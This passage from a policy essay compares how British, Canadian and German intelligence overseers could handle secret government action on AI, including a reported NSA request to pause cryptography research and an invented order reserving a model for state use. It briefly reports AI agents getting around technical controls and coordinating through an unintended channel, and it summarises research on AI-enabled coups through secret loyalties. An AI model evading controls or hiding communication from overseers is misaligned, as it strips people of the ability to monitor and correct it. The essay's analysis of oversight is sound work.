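Weak committees can also become stronger. Legislatures often give a committee modest powers at first, to reassure the agencies, and add to them once its members have shown that they can keep secrets. The ISC gained the right to examine operations this way, though it took almost twenty years, and committees in Australia and New Zealand have also acquired new powers and roles. But committees don't gain powers automatically. The NSICOP Act requires a parliamentary review five years after it came into force, which would be the obvious time to strengthen the committee. In its 2025 report, NSICOP complained that this review was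 three years overdue.

Parliament can also limit the danger by setting up another review body alongside the committee. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition, argued in *Parliamentary Committee Oversight* that a parliamentary committee would be welcome but not enough, and that Canada also needed a strong review body separate from Parliament. Canada created one, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), in 2019.

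The risk of false reassurance also depends on how candid the overseer is. When the ISC could not question the officers involved in the rendition cases, it ended its inquiry and told the public why, so ministers could not present the report as an exoneration. The critics are right about an overseer that declares itself satisfied after seeing only part of the evidence, but false reassurance is harder when the overseer reports what the government withheld.

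## Which features would work for secret government action on AI

The oversight rules in all three countries developed around spies, wiretaps and government files. A government that wants to act secretly on AI will usually have to deal with a private company, because companies build the most capable models and know most about what those models can do. The government could give a company a secret order, reach a private understanding with it about a dangerous discovery, or use AI secretly in its own agencies.

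These three kinds of action leave different evidence. An order leaves a text, which a law can require the minister to send to someone. Secret use of AI leaves contracts, budgets and computer logs, often inside an agency that already has an overseer. A private understanding may leave only a few emails and the memories of the people present, so it is the hardest to oversee. There is a recent example from the United States.

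### The American pause on cryptography research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, during tests of models they had not yet released, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet were flawed. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

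Two days before the statement, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked for the research to stop, a request the statement does not mention. According to the summary of that report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency asked both labs to halt the work and to confine anything further to a small team that coordinated with it. A Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* added Google to the labs involved. It cited unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's research had come to a standstill in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) was less sure that every lab had complied, but traced the talks back to the summer.

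There were good reasons for secrecy, because anyone who learns that a cipher has a flaw knows where to start looking for it, and organisations need time to change their systems. The government did warn the public on 2 December, without revealing the methods. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it would also gain if it alone knew of a weakness. According to Reuters, it is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings, which would help with either task. Nobody has shown that it wanted the pause for its own advantage, and outsiders cannot check.

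VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He was mostly impressed, and called the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. His judgement may be fair in this case, but a legislator cannot learn from it which models the government rejected or why.

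No formal order is publicly known. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposed rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". When a company agrees with the government, ministers do not need an order, so a law such as Canada's, which requires them to report secret orders to NSICOP, would not apply.

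### Which AI bodies the overseers can reach

The AI Security Institute is Britain's main public body for testing advanced models. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was not on the ISC's list. Andy Burnham then abolished the department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce began to serve the Prime Minister.

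The institute therefore now shares a department with two units that the ISC oversees, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The institute and the taskforce are still not on the ISC's list. The ISC would say that its remit already covers the institute's security work, but this depends on its own broad reading of the 2013 Act. It has a stronger claim to oversee the institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described the institute and the centre working together on the risks of advanced models, so the ISC could ask GCHQ for its side of the correspondence.

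The same reorganisation also weakened the ISC's case for overseeing the Investment Security Unit, which would advise on a foreign takeover of a British AI company. The ISC's best argument had been that the unit sat inside the National Security Secretariat. That argument no longer applies because the reorganisation moved the unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

An oversight remit defined by a list of organisations works badly when government is reorganised this much. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that parts of the abolished department had still not been reassigned. When the institute published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website on 30 November, the page's footer still placed the institute in the old department.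 Narayan has announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents. Whether the ISC may oversee that team could depend on which office runs it.

Which department acts matters much less in Canada. NSICOP and NSIRA, the expert review agency, may both review national security activities in any federal department, including the industry department, which set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024. General research on safe AI might fall outside their remits, but a decision to restrict a model on security grounds would be hard to classify as anything other than a national security activity. Under their Acts, neither body has a right to see Cabinet confidences.

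German law covers the state's own use of AI more fully than British or Canadian law does. According to Großwald, the intelligence reform creates legal bases for AI analysis and for biometric matching of people's images. It also lets the BND keep the content of communications collected through strategic surveillance for up to six months, and the associated traffic data for up to twelve. *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026) describes one purpose of this retention as "cold-start" analysis, in which a service that has just learned of a suspect searches back through the data it already holds.

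Germany's Independent Control Council must approve intrusive measures in advance, so its control over AI analysis will depend largely on whether running a new model over old data counts as one. A human analyst could read only a tiny part of six months of intercepted messages, which gave people some protection however wide the original collection was. A model could read all of them. If only the collection needs the Council's approval, the later analysis, which is more intrusive, can go ahead without it.

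The reform concerns what the intelligence services may do. If a German economics minister made a secret deal with an AI lab without involving the services, the deal would fall outside the Control Panel's remit.

### A hypothetical order for sole use of a model

The following case is invented. A lab has trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any other. Two companies and a university have early access, and the lab plans to release the model in six weeks. A minister orders the lab to cut off the outside testers, cancel the release and give the state sole use of the model. The order also forbids the lab to mention it. The country's foreign or signals intelligence service starts using the model that week.

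The government could reasonably argue that a general release of the model could do serious harm. The Intelligence and Security Committee has published an official assessment that many states and criminals already use AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. That would justify stopping the release, but it is a weaker reason for the state to keep the model to itself.

Each country is assumed here to have a law that permits the order but does not mention oversight. For Britain this is hypothetical, because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model among ten gaps in the country's rules.

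**United Kingdom.** The minister for AI does not run any of the organisations that the ISC oversees, so nobody has to tell the committee about the order. Under the Memorandum of Understanding, GCHQ should keep the committee informed of its own work, but it has no deadline for doing so. If members noticed an unexplained payment in GCHQ's quarterly report, they could ask about it, because the bar on current operations covers particular operational matters, not an agency's spending or policy. A minister could still withhold the details as sensitive. A judge would have to approve GCHQ's warrants to hack particular targets, but would have no say over who else may use the model.

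**Germany.** The overseers' remit again excludes the order itself but covers the BND's use of the model. The government must report events of particular importance, and sole control of such a tool looks like one, but the government decides what qualifies and can delay its report. Once the Control Panel knew, it could demand the contract and the BND's test results, and send its Standing Representative to question the officers using the model. It could not compel the lab's engineers to answer, because they do not work for a federal authority. The Independent Control Council could refuse to approve a particular intrusive measure. The two companies and the university would still have lost their access.

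**Canada.** NSICOP and NSIRA could examine the industry department and the signals intelligence agency together, which neither European committee could do. But nobody would have to tell them about the action, because the 90-day notices required by the 2026 cyber security law concern telecoms companies and operators of designated vital systems, and an AI lab is not obviously either. If the cabinet had approved the order, they could not see the cabinet's papers. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves the agency's authorisations for collecting foreign intelligence but not those for its cyber attacks.

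| | United Kingdom | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of the order? | Nobody | Nobody, though the Control Panel should hear of the BND's use | Nobody |
| By when? | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| What could overseers see? | GCHQ's papers, unless a minister refuses | The BND's files, staff and premises, with exceptions | Papers from every department involved, except Cabinet confidences and other exclusions |
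| Could they stop the order? | No | No | No, unless it was an unpublished order under the Emergencies Act |
| Whom could they tell? | Parliament, after the Prime Minister has removed passages | The public, if two thirds agree | Parliament, after the Prime Minister has removed passages |

Only in Canada would an overseer who lost patience and revealed the order in parliament risk prosecution.

In all three countries, the testers who lost their access would be the first outsiders to notice anything. They would know only that the lab had withdrawn the model. The lab could call this a safety precaution, and the testers would have little reason to doubt it.

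### What is different about AI

Secret programmes have always moved faster than committees, but AI widens the gap. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were beating that trend. The ISC began an inquiry into cloud computing in May 2021. Its secret report reached the Prime Minister on 5 January 2026, according to a ministerial statement in *Intelligence and security committee*, and the government's secret reply followed in March. At that rate of progress, task length would double about eleven times during an equally long inquiry into an agency's use of a model, and the agency would have replaced the model several times before members reported.

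Companies also hold much of the evidence. NSICOP has a right to information that departments control, and the Control Panel's right covers the government and its employees. Neither right normally covers a lab's training records, safety tests or internal messages. In the summer's incidents, as Narayan described them, AI agents got around technical controls, and in one case hundreds of them coordinated through a channel nobody had intended. An overseer would need the logs to find out what such agents did and whether anybody told them to do it. The government might not have those logs if the agents ran on the company's computers.

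Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who has worked on national security in the White House, discusses the problem of technical judgement in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are already a black box to the public because their work is secret. The AI systems they use are a second, because even the officials who rely on a system may be unable to explain why it produced a particular answer. Overseers normally test a decision by asking officials for their reasons. If officials can say only that the model gave a high score, overseers cannot examine the reasoning any further.

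Her argument needs slight qualification, because the reasons people give are not always reliable either, as MI5's false evidence about Agent X showed. An overseer can also run a model a thousand times on slightly different cases to see what changes the answer, which it cannot do with an officer. But that takes access to the model and people who know how to test it. None of the parliamentary bodies has technical staff of that kind, though the Control Panel can appoint an outside expert.

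The loss of human insiders may matter most in the long run. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the observation that even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of that work instead. They describe three ways this could help a small group to seize power:

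- leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally;
- somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone;
- a few people could have sole access to capabilities that everyone else lacks.

The hypothetical order creates the third of these conditions, even if the minister who signs it has the best intentions.

Their scenario assumes systems that can replace much of a government's workforce, and no country has handed over its army or civil service to such systems. The weaker claim, that every job given to an AI system removes a person who might have objected, is worrying even without a coup. Insiders have often been a poor safeguard, and those in MI5 who knew the truth about Agent X did not correct the record. But one officer's indiscretion to a journalist had created the evidence that later exposed the lie. An AI system that follows orders and never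 talks to journalists would leave overseers more dependent on the formal rules.

### Finding out in time

A remit defined by function rather than by department works because secret tasks move between offices, and AI work in Whitehall has just moved on a large scale. Canada's version is the best of the three, but a government could still argue that a decision about an AI model is industrial policy and so falls outside the remit. A law on AI could avoid most of that argument by covering any secret government action that restricts who may develop, study or use an AI model, whichever department takes it. It could also cover the state's own use of AI in any secret security work, including work by the police and armed forces.

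Even with a perfect remit, the ISC would not have learned of the Afghan data breach. A fixed deadline for disclosure would help, because the people keeping the secret would no longer decide when to disclose it. Canada's 90-day deadline is too long for AI, since the hypothetical model would have been due for release less than halfway through that period. Canada's Emergencies Act allows two days, and sending a security-cleared committee a copy of an AI order is no harder than sending it a copy of an emergency regulation.

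The duty would have to cover requests as well as orders, or ministers could avoid it by asking companies to act instead of ordering them to. But officials talk to AI companies all the time, and a committee that received a note of every conversation would soon stop reading them. A reasonable threshold would be a request that a company stop a line of research, hold back a model or limit who may use it, and that it keep the request secret. The NSA's approach to the labs, as reported, would meet this threshold, but most safety advice would not.

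Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action. Under American law, the President must approve a covert action in writing, and the government must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may tell only eight leading members of Congress, or tell the committees late and explain why. This seems a good pattern for state use of AI because it allows an exception for emergencies but requires somebody senior to sign for using it.

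An overseer should see the order, the advice to ministers, the tests behind that advice and the agreement with the lab. A one-sentence notice would achieve little. The ISC's experience with the Syrian drone strike shows why overseers need original papers, and the need is greater for a technology that few ministers understand. Officials might tell a minister in a summary that a model "poses an unacceptable cyber risk", while the test results might show that it succeeded in two of fifty attempts, or only when given the source code.

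Some of those papers will be on the company's servers, so the right of access has to cover them. The simplest way would be to require the government to obtain and keep a copy of whatever it relied on. The law should also let a company that receives a secret order, and its employees, speak to the overseer without breaking the order. Neither Germany's protection for insiders nor Canada's law on critical computer systems does this.

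The third-party rule will hinder all of this because most of the leading AI labs are American. If the NSA gave GCHQ or the BND details of a broken cipher, the ISC and the Control Panel might never see them without US consent, which would be much harder to get during a crisis than beforehand.

### Stopping an act and surviving an election

Prior approval is worth the delay when nobody can undo the act. A pause in research does not need it, because the lab can start again, even if rivals gain some time. Using a model to wreck a foreign power station plainly does need it. Reserving a model for the state's sole use falls in between. A minister could restore outside testers' access after a week with little harm done, but after a year the state would have built its operations around the model and the testers would have fallen behind.

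Ministers could therefore have the power to impose such an order immediately, but it would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless an outside body confirmed it. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, by contrast, a secret order stands until the committee revokes it. Requiring confirmation would make the government argue its case while the facts are fresh, and an order would not stay in force just because a committee was slow or divided.

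The exception for urgent cases has to be narrow. When the ISC examined the rules for intercepting MPs' communications, it accepted that somebody else should be able to approve an interception if the Prime Minister was unavailable because of illness or travel, but obtained a commitment that the Prime Minister would always be told afterwards. Ministers at first left the substitute's qualifications to a draft code of practice, and the ISC replied that future governments could weaken anything that was not in the Act. The limits on an urgent power over AI would be open to similar weakening, because officials can describe almost any advance in AI as urgent.

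Whoever gives consent needs to know every intended use, as in Operation Eikonal, and a model is even easier to repurpose than a cable. An approval to use a model to find flaws in Britain's own networks should lapse if GCHQ starts using it to attack other networks.

AI has strengthened the case for giving the ISC independent staff. The Cabinet Office, which employs the present staff, now also runs AI strategy and houses the AI Security Institute. If the ISC borrowed an expert from the institute to examine a secret order, that expert might have to criticise a decision by their own department. Hiring its own experts would be better, but they are scarce, and the labs and the agencies want them too. Sharing a small technical team with the judges who oversee surveillance would be cheaper than each body building its own.

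Continuity is easy to overlook and would take very little to provide. Britain's last gap without an ISC was longer than the time it took the cyber abilities of leading models to double. An election campaign is also the worst time for a government to have sole use of a powerful model without oversight, because it could use the model to study voters or break into an opponent's email. There is no sign that any of the three governments has done this, but Forethought's argument about exclusive access is strongest in those weeks. Germany's rule that the old Control Panel stays at work would cover them. Britain could name a few peers and former judges to receive notices while Parliament is dissolved.

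The final say on redaction would be the hardest feature to apply to secret action on AI. It worked for the Mandelson papers because ISC members could judge whether a diplomatic message was dangerous or merely embarrassing. They would find this much harder with a passage on cryptography, where a few words about the type of flaw might save an attacker months. The ISC already has a procedure that would help. When it rejects a deletion and the agency believes that publishing the passage would be seriously damaging, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. The committee could test that argument if it had its own expert present.

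The rules for publication could also depend on the type of fact. On 2 December the American government told the public that a problem existed and what to do about it, while the labs withheld the method. An overseer could have the final say on publishing that an order exists, which law it rests on and who may use the model. Security officials could decide about technical details, and a judge could settle disputes. The first three are the facts voters need, and publishing them would rarely help an attacker.

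### Courts, regulators and open committees

Judges may be better suited than a committee of legislators to some of this oversight. They are more independent of the government, have experience of secret evidence and can quash an unlawful order, so they are the obvious people to decide whether the law permits one. But apart from approving warrants, courts act only when somebody sues. A lab whose only customer is the state may be well paid and have no wish to sue, and the companies that lost access do not know that there is an order to challenge. In the American case, the labs cooperated and OpenAI's head publicly defended the government's right to decide, so it is hard to see who would have sued.

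An expert regulator would deal with the labs every week, so it would notice if a model it had been testing suddenly disappeared. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It relies on the labs' goodwill, so it has no guarantee of seeing new models before release or hearing about incidents. The committee identifies ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and legal powers of access. Filling those gaps would produce the technical evidence that a parliamentary overseer lacks.

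But a regulator is still part of the state, and a minister who can silence a lab could probably silence the regulator too. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill to test the leading models for such dangers. That skill made it the natural choice to handle the discovery, but also made it a party to the secret. Someone outside the agency has to ask whether it was right, and it would be acceptable for them to have slightly less expertise if they were much more independent.

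Open committees work much faster than secret ones. On 13 October 2026 the business committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It agreed its report four weeks later. The comparison with the ISC's cloud inquiry is somewhat unfair, because the business committee used public material and had already heard some evidence on AI in April. But a report is much more useful if it appears while the subject is still current.

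Publicity by itself also puts pressure on the government. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the summer's incidents. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough and told him she would publish his answer. The Prime Minister took questions from the Liaison Committee on 30 November and argued that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

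The hearing of 13 October also shows the limit of what an open committee can do. If VandeHei's account is right, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had by then been talking privately to the US government for months about weaknesses in encryption that Britain's banks and hospitals also use. Representatives of all three companies appeared before the committee. But the talks were still secret, so the MPs had no reason to ask about them unless somebody had told them, and the witnesses could hardly have answered in public. A cleared committee that had received a notice that summer could have asked in private.
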